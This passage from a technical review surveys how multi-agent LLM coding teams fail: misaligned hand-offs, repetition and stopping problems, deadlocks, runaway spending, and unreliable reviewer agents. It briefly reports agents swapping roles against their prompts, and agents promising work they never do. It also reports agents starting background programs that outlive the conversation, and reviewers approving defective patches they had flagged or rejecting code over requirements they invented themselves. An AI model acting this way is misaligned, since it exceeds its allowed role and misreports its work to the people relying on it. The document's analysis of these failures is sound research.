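Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to remove the failures in MAST. They compare agent teams to human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. The repairs support part of this argument, since ChatDev improved without a change of model. But this shows only that design matters, and gives little indication of how much a better model would have improved the original design.

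Their own counts suggest that a better model helps with some failures more than others. When Qwen replaced CodeLlama in ChatDev, runs with task derailment fell from 76 to 9 in 100, but runs with step repetition only fell from 97 to 96, and runs in which the agents didn't recognise when to stop fell from 97 to 94. In MetaGPT, the same change reduced repetition from 99 to 35 and the stopping problem from 76 to 3. Something about ChatDev's design therefore probably causes the repetition, unless the labelling model mislabels ChatDev's normal rounds of review as repetition.

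The collection's main models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by the standards of late 2026. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones by running Magentic-One three times on 50 checked issues from SWE-bench. The team solved 18% of the issues with Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and 62% with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort. That gain of 44 points, with no change to the team's organisation, is nearly three times the best gain from redesigning ChatDev. The tasks were different, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that Cemri and colleagues put too little weight on the model.

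It is unclear how many of the 38% of issues that remained unsolved failed because of the team arrangement. Some may have been too hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro in any arrangement, and Sowietzki and colleagues didn't run the same model as a single agent outside Magentic-One.

They also tested a cheaper arrangement, in which Gemini 3 Flash did the work and could get advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Versions of this arrangement differed in how the team decided when to consult the stronger model. A language model assigned each failed run one main failure mode from MAST, and people checked a sample of the labels.

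| When the team asked for advice | Issues solved | Failures mainly in verification | Failures mainly from ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 86% | Not stated |
| At random points | 28.0% | 68% | 16% |
| When the orchestrator chose to | 29.3% | 83% | 0% |
| At the start and end, and when progress stalled | 41.3% | 46% | 47% |
| When a small trained program chose to | 48.0% | 34% | 58% |

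Well-timed advice prevented many verification failures, but Gemini 3 Flash often ignored useful recommendations. Across all the experiments, ignored input accounted for 17.3% of failures, compared with 1.9% of the labels in MAST. Part of the difference arises because this team includes an advisor, whose input can be ignored. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to assume that a newer model will have the same problems as GPT-4o, just less often.

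The orchestrator could ask for advice at any time but did so only 0.41 times per issue, mostly late in the run. The trained program asked 2.78 times. Random consultation was nearly as frequent, at 2.53 times per issue, but its solve rate was 20 percentage points lower, so the timing of advice mattered.

There is also some evidence that a stronger model doesn't fix every failure. *OrchestraBench* (2026) inserted faults into a chain of arithmetic steps carried out by Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. All three models always recovered from faulty tool calls but never from two less visible faults, "context pollution" and "premature action". However, arithmetic is much simpler than software development. Also, if an inserted fault removes the information needed to notice it, no model could recover unless the team had another source of information, such as a test or the original request.

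### Misunderstandings at hand-offs

Many of the misalignment failures occur at hand-offs. From the MAST traces, He estimates that about one hand-off in sixteen goes off target. If each hand-off carries the same independent risk, the chance that at least one of *n* goes wrong is:

```
1 − 0.939^n
```

This gives an estimated misalignment rate of 22% for runs with four hand-offs and 59% for runs with fourteen. ChatDev typically has fourteen, and 62% of its runs contain misalignment, which is close to the estimate. MetaGPT has four but shows misalignment in 63% of runs, so most of its problems must have another cause. The estimate depends mainly on Magentic-One, where the number of hand-offs varies a lot. It may also be too high, since a run that has gone wrong tends to continue longer and produce more hand-offs.

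Cemri and colleagues suggest that agents fail at what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and need. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, found 39 clear cases of this failure in 242 traces with misalignment labels. In one, the coder entered a time with hours and minutes in a field that takes only a whole hour, and the tester should have checked the format before testing the schedule. All 13 ChatDev traces they examined were ambiguous. Their criteria also required a clear question and answer about what the other agent knew, so 39 is probably an underestimate. Still, many misalignment labels seem to reflect problems with tools or procedures.

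Making the agents compare their work is a more direct remedy, whatever the cause. *RTADev* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team with much the same five roles as MetaGPT. In its example, the user wants an app that lets people resize a sticker, but the project manager mentions only adjusting the sticker "to a suitable size" in the plan, and the programmer fixes its size at 300 by 300.

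RTADev tries to catch such changes before the next agent builds on them. When the programmer finishes, each earlier agent compares the code with its own document, using a list of specific questions. The product manager checks that the code implements every required feature, and the architect checks that it uses the planned technologies and data structures. If everyone approves, the code goes into a shared store of accepted work. Otherwise, the agents that objected read one another's comments and revise their own comments before the programmer tries again. The experiments allowed up to three such attempts. The architect's design and the project manager's plan go through the same procedure.

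Liu and colleagues tested the teams on 120 small websites, desktop programs and games, all with GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Required features that worked | Text tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 37.2% | 1,953 | 15 seconds |
| MetaGPT | 34.7% | 44,122 | 68 seconds |
| ChatDev | 41.0% | 39,319 | 389 seconds |
| RTADev | 63.8% | 70,653 | 144 seconds |

The gain over ChatDev is large, but RTADev used 1.8 times as many text tokens as ChatDev and 36 times as many as the model alone. Liu and colleagues write that it uses less time and fewer tokens than ChatDev, but their figures support only the claim about time. They didn't give the single model a comparable budget to check and revise its work.

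On 60 of the tasks, they also removed the checks one at a time. With all the checks in place, 71.7% of the features worked, compared with 40.8% with none. The figure was 60.7% without the check on the architect's design, 55.6% without the check on the project manager's plan, and 49.1% without the check on the code. Comparing the finished code with the earlier documents therefore seems to matter most, although agreeing on the plan also helps. The agents don't need to share an intention in any deep sense for this to work, since they only compare documents and answer specific questions about them.

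### Finding the agent that caused a failure

After a failed run, a team's builders want to know which agent to change. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. Suppose the developer swaps day and month in `parse_date` for all customers, the reviewer approves the patch, and the tester tests only French orders. The developer's edit is the decisive error, because correcting it would have prevented the wrong dates on American invoices. But a proper review or a test on American orders would also have prevented them, so the shop might avoid more future mistakes by improving the reviewer or the tester, even though neither made the decisive error.

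Language models are poor at finding the step that caused a failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a benchmark called Who&When, which tests three approaches in which a model reads the whole trace at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly narrows the search to one half. Even leading models rarely identified the right step. The cause may lie many steps before the first visible symptom, and an agent's bad decision doesn't normally produce an error message the way a program crash does.

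Other methods use more than a single reading of the trace. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) distinguishes methods that look for patterns, ask a model to reason, train a specialized model, or intervene in the run. For example, FAMAS compares how agents behave in successful and failed runs and ranks them as suspected causes of failure. It needs several runs, and an agent that appears mostly in difficult jobs could rank high without having caused any failures.

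DoVer intervenes by changing an intermediate state and checking whether the failure disappears. In the date example, it could replace the faulty edit with a correct one and let the reviewer and tester continue. This comes closest to directly testing whether an error meets the definition of decisive. However, a language model may respond differently each time, so one successful rerun doesn't prove that the edit caused the failure.

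Showing a model only selected parts of a trace can help it find the cause of a failure. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that detects abnormal runs and chooses which parts of their traces to pass to the model. Across six existing methods, the filter improved accuracy by 11.2% at identifying the responsible agent and by 7.7% at identifying the responsible step.

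*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often have enough information to identify the step responsible for a failure but name a different one. The study used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values while it processes the trace. A method based on this internal information consistently did better than asking the model directly, but it requires access to those values, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't normally provide.

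## Why do agent teams repeat themselves or fail to stop?

Most teams let a language model decide when the work is finished, and the model can get this wrong in several ways. An agent may have lost the record of a finished step, may fail to detect that the job is done, or may be waiting for another agent that is waiting for it. In the MAST traces, step repetition made up 15.7% of the failure labels, and failure to detect when to stop made up another 12.4%. A cap on rounds or spending ends the loops it covers, but a team also needs to check the work itself to determine whether it is finished.

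### Repeating a step after losing its record

If the harness compacts an agent's record and the summary leaves out a step, the agent may well carry out that step again. Suppose the developer is looking for everything that uses `parse_date`:

| Operation | What happens | What the record holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | The developer searches the invoice code and finds `parse_date` | The search and its result |
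| 32 | The developer opens the long delivery page | The search, its result and the page, which fill the record |
| (none) | The harness compacts the record | "The developer is checking where the shop uses `parse_date`" |
| 33 | The developer searches the invoice code | The search and its result |
| 34 | The developer opens the delivery page | The same text as after operation 32 |

If the delivery page fills the record every time, the developer never reaches the edit. A summary listing the finished searches would break the loop.

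Compaction loops have cost users money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of agents that overspent, including two about compaction loops in Claude Code. In one of those two, a single user spent $235 in four days.

An agent can also repeat itself when its record of past actions is complete. A language model continues the text it receives, so a record that contains the same search four times makes a fifth more likely. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites research on these self-reinforcing loops and notes that many recent models no longer have the simple form of the problem, although models that reason at length can still get stuck in loops.

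### Carrying on after the work is done

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long single agents continue after they have solved a task. They saved the patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version to find the first correct one. The agents never saw these tests.

In the main experiments, which used two open-weight models, 35% to 60% of the steps in the median successful run came after the first correct patch. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct patch by step 9 and then took another 10 steps. About half or more of the extra steps were checks, such as running tests or writing new ones, and most of the rest were reading files.

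Some of this checking is necessary, because an agent that can't see the official tests has to find out for itself whether its patch works. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what a better stopping rule could save. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent kept working, broke the patch and submitted a wrong one.

Any agent in a team can prolong the work by giving another agent something to do. When the tests for `parse_date` pass, the tester might report this to the developer, which then tidies the function. The reviewer now has a new edit to read, and the tester has new code to test.

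### Courtesies and swapped roles

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) documented what happens when two GPT-3.5 agents keep talking to each other. One agent played a user who gives instructions, such as a stock trader who wants a trading program, and the other played an assistant who carries them out, such as a Python programmer. The assistant had to end each solution by asking for the next request, which kept the conversation going but gave it no natural end.

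Some pairs of agents thanked each other or said goodbye indefinitely, sometimes even after recognising that they were in a loop. This is probably because the harness requires a reply to every message, and a reply to "thank you" is another courtesy. An agent that notices the loop can't end it if it can only send another message.

*MARG* (2024), a system in which agents review scientific papers, had the same problem. Its leader agent thanked the others, they replied "you're welcome", and the leader thanked them for replying. The harness now checks for duplicate messages and tells the agent not to repeat them. Agents can also output a set phrase to signal that they are not responding.

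In other CAMEL conversations, the agents swapped roles: the assistant agent began giving instructions and the user agent followed them, even though the prompts forbade this. Li and colleagues also saw assistants repeat an instruction back to the user agent, or promise to do something and never do it. In a software team, a reviewer with permission to edit the patch might start rewriting it, which would leave nobody to review it.

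*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) found that roles rarely flipped in the first six messages of the CAMEL conversations. In one example, an accountant is supposed to instruct an actor who helps with financial records. By the ninth message, the accountant is offering to enter the expenses, and the actor asks for the next request.

Conversations with flipped roles averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for all conversations. Das and colleagues suggest that models keep to their roles less reliably as a conversation grows. That is plausible, but a longer conversation also has more messages in which a flip can occur, and a flip may itself prolong the conversation. The rate of flipping also differed up to tenfold between occupations, and conversation length did not explain the difference.

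### Twelve pairs and a Fibonacci game

Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, let 12 pairs of agents talk for up to 10,000 iterations, far longer than anyone would in practice. In each pair, a designer and a programmer took strict turns. Their task was to write a mathematical game in C based on the Fibonacci numbers. The pairs used open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Neither agent's prompt explained how to end the conversation.

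Four pairs had a correct program in the first iteration, but only one, two copies of DeepSeek-R1, kept it to the end. The other three lost it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations. In most cases, the designer started the drift by raising a related topic. The remaining eight pairs never had a correct program. Stopping every conversation after one iteration would therefore have produced four correct programs instead of one.

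Most pairs of agents eventually repeated themselves, two of them for more than 9,600 iterations. A pair of Gemma 3 models said goodbye to each other near the end. In two pairs, the designer and programmer swapped roles.

The successful pair also repeated itself, for 7,655 iterations. The repetition was probably harmless but unhelpful, because the program was correct from the start and the programmer's messages largely copied the designer's word for word. Most of the pair's messages contained no code, only instructions for compiling and running the program. Basu and colleagues suggest, however, that the repetition may have helped to refine the solution.

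Compiling was a poor sign of success, since every C program from two of the pairs compiled but neither pair had a correct solution. The study used one open-ended task and fairly small models, and people judged which programs were correct, so its exact numbers may not hold for a stronger team. It does clearly show that a team can lose a good solution in extra rounds.

### A reviewer that never approves

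A review loop can go on forever even when each message makes sense. In the online shop, the developer and reviewer might go back and forth over the `day_first` setting:

| Round | The reviewer's objection | The developer's change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Callers may forget to choose a date order | Makes `day_first` compulsory |
| 2 | Old invoice code now fails because it doesn't set `day_first` | Makes `day_first` optional |
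| 3 | Callers may forget to choose a date order | Makes `day_first` compulsory |

After round 3, the code is the same as after round 1. Both objections are reasonable, but no version satisfies both unless somebody updates the old invoice code, which neither agent has proposed.

A simple calculation shows how long a review should take if there is no such conflict. Suppose each round ends in approval with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Then:

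```
average number of rounds until approval  =  1/p
chance of no approval within R rounds    =  (1 − p)^R
```

With *p* = 0.3, approval takes 3.3 rounds on average, and the chance of no approval within five rounds is 0.7⁵, or 17%. To bring this chance below 1%, the team would have to allow 13 rounds.

The calculation is too optimistic when some disputes can't be settled. Suppose half of all patches have a 60% chance of approval in each round, and the other half have no chance because of a conflict like the one above. The first round ends in approval 30% of the time, but 51% of patches are still unapproved after five rounds, and allowing 13 rounds barely changes that. The chance of approval in the next round is 17% after one rejection and below 1% after five rejections. A long series of rejections is therefore a good reason to ask someone else to decide rather than allow more rounds.

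Earlier rounds also influence later ones because the agents reread the same argument. The reviewer's prompt in round 3 contains its objection from round 1 and the developer's reply, so the reviewer is likely to reach much the same view again. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated itself, the conversation settled into a pattern that depended on the model rather than the topic. Those debates didn't involve code, but they suggest that additional rounds are not independent attempts at the problem.

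Earlier rounds can also make approval more likely. The developer may fix exactly what the reviewer criticised, as it should. Or the reviewer may approve a patch that is no better because it has read the same argument several times. Using a new reviewer each round, without the record of earlier rounds, would make the rounds more independent, but each reviewer might raise new objections.

### Agents that wait for each other

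In a deadlock, each agent holds something another agent needs, and none of them lets go. Suppose two developers must each change both the date code and the invoice code, and the team allows only one agent at a time to claim a file:

```
Step 1:  Developer A claims dates.py.      Developer B claims invoices.py.
Step 2:  Developer A needs invoices.py.    Developer B needs dates.py.
Step 3:  Developer A waits.                Developer B waits.
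```

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on a classic version of this problem. Five agents, called philosophers, sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. At each step it can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five take the left fork at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat.

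The table shows how often the group got stuck in 20 or 30 attempts when the agents could not exchange messages. It also includes attempts in which the agents ran out of time.

| Agents | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

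Agents that chose at random got stuck least often, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Five copies of one model with the same instructions tend to reason the same way, so they reach for the same side. Choosing at random or taking turns breaks this symmetry. But taking turns didn't help Claude Opus 4.5, which waited in about 36% of its actions until time ran out.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that got stuck most often. A rule that told some agents to take the left fork first and others the right reduced deadlock to 0%. Three rounds of messages before each action also reduced it to 0%, but required four to five times as many model calls. A single round hardly helped, leaving deadlock at 87%. If all the agents announce their plans at once, none can adapt to the others' plans before acting. Letting the agents see their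 past steps made no detectable difference.

They conclude that the rules around the agents, not the model's capability, determine whether a group gets stuck. Their results support the claim about rules but don't rule out capability as a cause. Better rules completely fixed the problem for Gemini, but under identical rules Gemini got stuck in 90% of attempts and GPT-5.2 in 25%, a gap too large to be chance.

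The two developers could avoid their deadlock by always claiming files in alphabetical order. Both would try to claim `dates.py` first. Whichever agent got it could then claim `invoices.py`, while the other waited without holding either file.

### Stopping too early

Agents can also stop before the work is done. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes premature handoff, in which an agent stops before it has gathered enough evidence or tried to recover from a fault, from over-persistence, in which it continues after the evidence has shown that it needs outside help. For example, an agent that lacks the password for a test database should try to find out what is wrong, but shouldn't use its whole budget looking for a way around the login.

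Models differ greatly in how often they stop too early or never declare a job finished. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave agents 104 tasks, each to write a complete repository from a description. GPT-5 declared the job finished within 100 turns in 13.4% of tasks, which the benchmark counts as stopping early. In another 84.5% it never declared the job finished, often because it paused to ask the user whether to proceed. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early, and it failed to declare the job finished in only 1.9% of tasks.

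A stopping rule that suits one model may be wrong for another. A team built on GPT-5 would have needed an agent to answer its questions, but that agent would have had little to do in a team built on Claude Sonnet 4. The 100-turn limit is arbitrary, since an efficient agent could finish a small repository sooner, and both models are now old.

### What each stopping rule catches

Every stopping rule prevents some of these problems and can introduce another error:

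| Rule | What it catches | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Completion token | Courtesies and needless further work | The agent issues it too early or never |
| Agreement of two agents | One agent stopping too early | Both approve a faulty patch, or they never agree |
| Passed tests | Edits to code that already works | The tests miss a bug, or a faulty test never passes |
| Cap on rounds | Repetition and endless review | The cap cuts off work that is nearly finished |
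| Cap on spending | Loops that keep calling a model | The cap cuts off useful work, and misses agents that wait without calling a model |
| Detection of repeated states | Lost steps, courtesies and changes that undo each other | The rule stops useful repetition, such as checking on a slow test run |

A deadlock between agents that are simply waiting needs a time limit, because neither the number of rounds nor the bill increases.

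Requiring two agents to agree makes a review loop longer. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a strict rule: the team runs the tests only if a reviewer finds no flaws on its first reading and a critic immediately agrees. Otherwise, the main agent edits the code and the review starts again. If the reviewer approves 30% of versions and the critic agrees with 80% of those approvals, each version has a 24% chance of passing. Adding the critic would then raise the average number of rounds from 3.3 to 4.2, and the chance of no approval within five rounds from 17% to 25%. The stricter rule guards against a careless reviewer, but not against a bug that both agents overlook.

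A cap works only if it covers the loop that is running. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. That is less than 1% of the projects, but the scan detects only loops visible in the code, not agents that make no progress for other reasons.

One of these loops, in a project called Bisheng, calls a model again whenever its output includes another web search request. Each search lengthens the history, and the loop has no other way to end. The popular frameworks offer caps, but Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave them out, set them badly or put them outside the part that repeats. In the online shop, a cap of five review rounds wouldn't stop the developer agent from running a failing test a thousand times within the first round. *Agents of Chaos* describes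 a similar gap, in which agents with access to email and files readily started background programs that had no end condition and could keep running after the conversation reached its limit.

A cap on rounds also limits cost only loosely, because one round may be much longer than another. Khan reproduced a runaway loop with a very small spending limit and found that step caps let spending reach roughly fourteen times that limit. Tools that add up the cost after each call allowed one call too many. The safest method reserves the highest likely cost before each call and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it.

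Agents that share a budget can overspend if they check it at the same moment. If one dollar remains, two agents may both see it and both spend it. In Khan's test, agents overspent in all 30 runs when they checked the budget without coordinating, and in none of the 30 runs when the program let only one agent at a time read and change the balance.

Detecting repeated states is the closest approach to recognising a loop directly. The harness could compare the files and test results after each round with those of earlier rounds, and detect in round 3 that `day_first` had been compulsory before. An exact comparison misses agents that repeat the same point in new words. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) therefore compares the meaning of successive answers and stops when it has hardly changed for several rounds. This is riskier for code, where a one-word change such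 as switching `day_first` from true to false can affect every date in the shop.

Agent teams usually need several stopping rules. CAMEL ended a conversation when the user agent issued a completion token, when the assistant agent began giving instructions, after three rounds without an instruction, when either agent reached its token limit, or after 40 messages. The completion token ended normal conversations, and the other rules ended those that had gone wrong.

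The team also has to decide which version of the code to keep. With a simple cap, it delivers whatever the agents produced last, which in the Fibonacci game was often worse than their first version. If the harness saves each version that passes the tests, it can go back to the latest one when a cap ends the job.

### How often agents run away

Khan's catalogue contains 63 confirmed incidents of overspending in 21 open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026. It quotes a GitHub report as evidence for each one. The largest loss was about $2,150, for a single user.

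Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed action, are the largest group in the catalogue, with 27 of 110 entries. However, 47 of the 110 aren't incidents but other entries, such as requests for a spending limit, and two people who sorted the entries agreed only moderately on the groups. Just 11 entries fall mainly under delegation between agents, so the catalogue is better evidence about agents in general than about teams.

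It also can't show how common such incidents are. Khan found projects with these problems by searching for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and nobody knows how many jobs ran without trouble. The reports do show that runaway loops recurred in independently developed projects, including tools from major AI companies.

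## Do reviewer agents catch the developer's mistakes?

Reviewer agents catch some of the developer's mistakes, but they also approve many faulty patches and reject some sound ones. In a November 2026 test of three current models, the best reviewer rejected 55% of the faulty patches and 6% of the sound ones. Review helps most when the reviewer is more capable than the developer or has reliable tests to run. A weaker reviewer that rewrites code it has read but not run can make the program worse.

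### Reading a patch and running it

A reviewer can contribute a fresh reading, different instructions, a different model, or tests that it runs itself. Some reviewers only read the code, as the quality-assurance agents in MAGIS did. The reviewer in AutoDev's brief team trial noticed mistakes before any tests ran. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that a reader can easily miss. An option in Django was supposed to accept only true or false, and an agent's patch refused any value `not in (True, False)`. Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so Django still accepted 1. Running the code with the value 1 would have exposed the fault, provided the reviewer thought to try it.

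*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) lists other typical reading errors, such as guessing what a library function does from its name, or noticing a difference and wrongly dismissing it. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 93% of patches correctly when it could see the tests and a correct patch. Models can evidently follow code well when they know exactly what it has to do, but a reviewer of new code usually doesn't know this.

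### One hundred patches

Suppose a developer agent writes 100 patches, of which 30 are faulty. The reviewer rejects 60% of the faulty patches and 10% of the sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Rejected | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Accepted | 12 | 63 | 75 |

The faulty share falls from 30% to 16% (12 of 75), and the developer gets seven sound patches back. In general, if *f* is the faulty share before review, *d* the share of faulty patches the reviewer rejects, and *a* the share of sound patches it rejects, then:

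```
faulty share after review = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]
```

Review lowers the share of accepted code that is faulty only if the reviewer rejects faulty code at a higher rate (*d*) than correct code (*a*). If it rejects 60% of both, a faulty share of 30% stays at 30%.

The same reviewer is less useful to a better developer. If only 5 of the 100 patches are faulty, the reviewer rejects 3 of those and 9 or 10 of the sound ones, so about three quarters of its rejections are wrong.

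### Detection and false alarms

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested how well models review code just by reading it. They gave five models more than 700 small tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. On the HumanEval exercises, GPT-4o accepted only 2% of the faulty solutions but rejected 26% of the correct ones. It rejected 59% of the correct solutions when it also had to explain its verdict, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct solutions rose less, from 26% to 36%.

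In nearly half of the mistaken rejections, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement it had added itself. In the online shop, an example would be rejecting `parse_date` because it can't read Japanese dates when nobody had asked for that.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports the same tendency in reviews of hardware designs, where models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. Asking the models for their reasoning before the verdict was the most effective remedy. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the order may explain part of the harm they found.

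In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave reviewers the harder job of judging 90 agent-written Django patches, chosen from those that had passed the benchmark's original tests. After stricter tests and a check of every resulting label, 55 patches counted as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests, but couldn't see the benchmark's tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

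| Reviewer | Wrong patches rejected (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% / 53% / 55% | 6% / 6% / 6% | 4.4 / 9.5 / 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% / 40% / 51% | 6% / 9% / 9% | 2.3 / 2.7 / 4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% / 36% / 49% | 6% / 20% / 11% | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.8 |

Opus at medium or high effort performs nearly as well as the hypothetical reviewer. About one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that error rate, review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

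These reviewers erred mainly by accepting wrong code, whereas Jin and Chen's erred mainly by rejecting correct code. The original tests had already removed the obvious faults, and the prompt told the reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. The models were also newer and could run code, so the two studies don't show which difference contributed most to the opposite results.

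In 111 of the 290 wrong approvals, the reviewer described the defect in its comments and passed the patch anyway. Some of the wrong approvals may have been reasonable. A language model that checked the 55 wrong patches judged that for 32 of them, the original issue didn't ask for the behaviour that the strict test required. Only six patches clearly broke a stated requirement, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those. Of the 27 false alarms, 18 pointed to a real defect that was also in the official fix.

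### How much running tests helps

Guo and colleagues had the same reviewers judge 122 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues, and varied the evidence the reviewers saw. Ninety of the attempts were faulty. When GPT-4.1 saw an organised summary of the changes and requirements, it rejected 69% of the faulty attempts and 62% of the sound ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. It made no mistakes when it saw the results of the official tests, and with those results even a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters rejected 98% of the faulty attempts and none of the sound ones.

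The official tests had also determined which attempts counted as faulty, so the reviewers had in effect received the answers. The result still shows that a small model can use a decisive test about as well as a large one. A real team has to write its own tests for new work.

Guo and colleagues had a model write tests from the issue and the patch. The harness kept only tests that failed on the unrepaired code, and sent undecided cases to the small Llama reviewer. This combination rejected 76% of the faulty attempts, but also 66% of the sound ones. The tests decided few cases. When a test still failed after the patch, the patch was faulty 82% of the time. A single passing test was poor evidence that a patch worked, since the patch was sound in only 30% of those cases, compared with 26% of all attempts.

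*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that a correct program written by people passed only 30% to 56% of the whole test suites that models wrote from a specification, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5's suites failed the correct program 44% of the time but failed wrong programs only 13% of the time. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from just seven repositories. Still, a reviewer that relies on its own tests can reject correct code and approve wrong code.

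### Shared blind spots

In the 100-patch example, the reviewer is equally likely to notice any fault. Suppose instead that half of the faulty patches come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, and that it accepts all of those. It still rejects 60% of the other 15. A second reviewer doesn't help much if it shares the misunderstanding. In the rows with two reviewers, the team accepts a patch only if both approve it, and the reviewers' other errors are independent.

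| Reviewers | Faulty patches accepted | Sound patches sent back | Faulty share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with no shared blind spot | 12 | 7 | 16% |
| Two, with no shared blind spot | 5 | 13 | 8% |
| One, blind to half the faults | 21 | 7 | 25% |
| Two, blind to the same half | 17 | 13 | 23% |

With the blind spot, the second reviewer lowers the faulty share by only about two percentage points and nearly doubles the number of sound patches sent back.

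*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is normal when one model family both writes and reviews code, because both agents have learned from the same material and, without a separate specification, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adds that a separate tester can inherit a misunderstanding by reading the developer's code or explanation. Konstantinou (2026) found evidence of this in *On the risk of coding before testing*, where tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code detected significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. The tester in the online shop should therefore work from the customer's complaint before it opens the patch.

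The evidence is mixed on whether using a different model for the reviewer helps it catch more of the developer's mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. When the same model did two reviews, 52% to 62% of the errors found by either review were found by both. When Claude did one review and another model did the other, the overlap was 37% to 46%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude together found 64.

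However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the ten programs alone, though, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. Claude did about as well when it reviewed its work in the conversation that had produced it as when it used a fresh session. Song couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against the raw output, so these comparisons are tentative.

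*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied repairs that models made to programs after a change in an interface the programs use. It found no sign that a model's tests are especially likely to miss its own errors. Tests by the model that wrote the repair let through 16% of the wrong repairs, and tests by other models let through 19%. The test writer's ability seemed to matter more. Tests by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 24% of wrong programs, compared with 7% for tests by GPT-5.6-luna.

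### Repairs and damage along a chain of roles

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how each agent in a chain of three changed the answer it received. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the task with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result and could change it. After each step, a program compared the answer with the correct one. Changing a wrong answer to a right one counted as a repair, and the reverse counted as harm.

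The tasks were multiple-choice questions: 127 on programming, 283 on logic and 263 from exams. No agent wrote or ran a program, so the results apply to checking answers rather than patches. As a critic, GPT-4o repaired 5.2% of the answers and harmed 0.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 2.7% and harmed 0.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 3.0% and harmed 1.9%. The percentages appear to be shares of all questions. They aren't a fair ranking of the critics, because each critic followed different agents and so had a different number of mistakes to repair.

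The next table compares Barrak's results for the share of wrong answers at different points. The mixed team has GPT-4o as planner, Claude Sonnet 4 as executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro as critic.

| Questions | After a GPT-4o planner | After three GPT-4o agents | After the mixed team | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Logic | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
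| Exams | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 7.6% |

Adding two more GPT-4o agents produced no net improvement on programming and logic, but it removed nearly half of the errors on the exam questions. The mixed team did much better, but it never outperformed its strongest member working alone.

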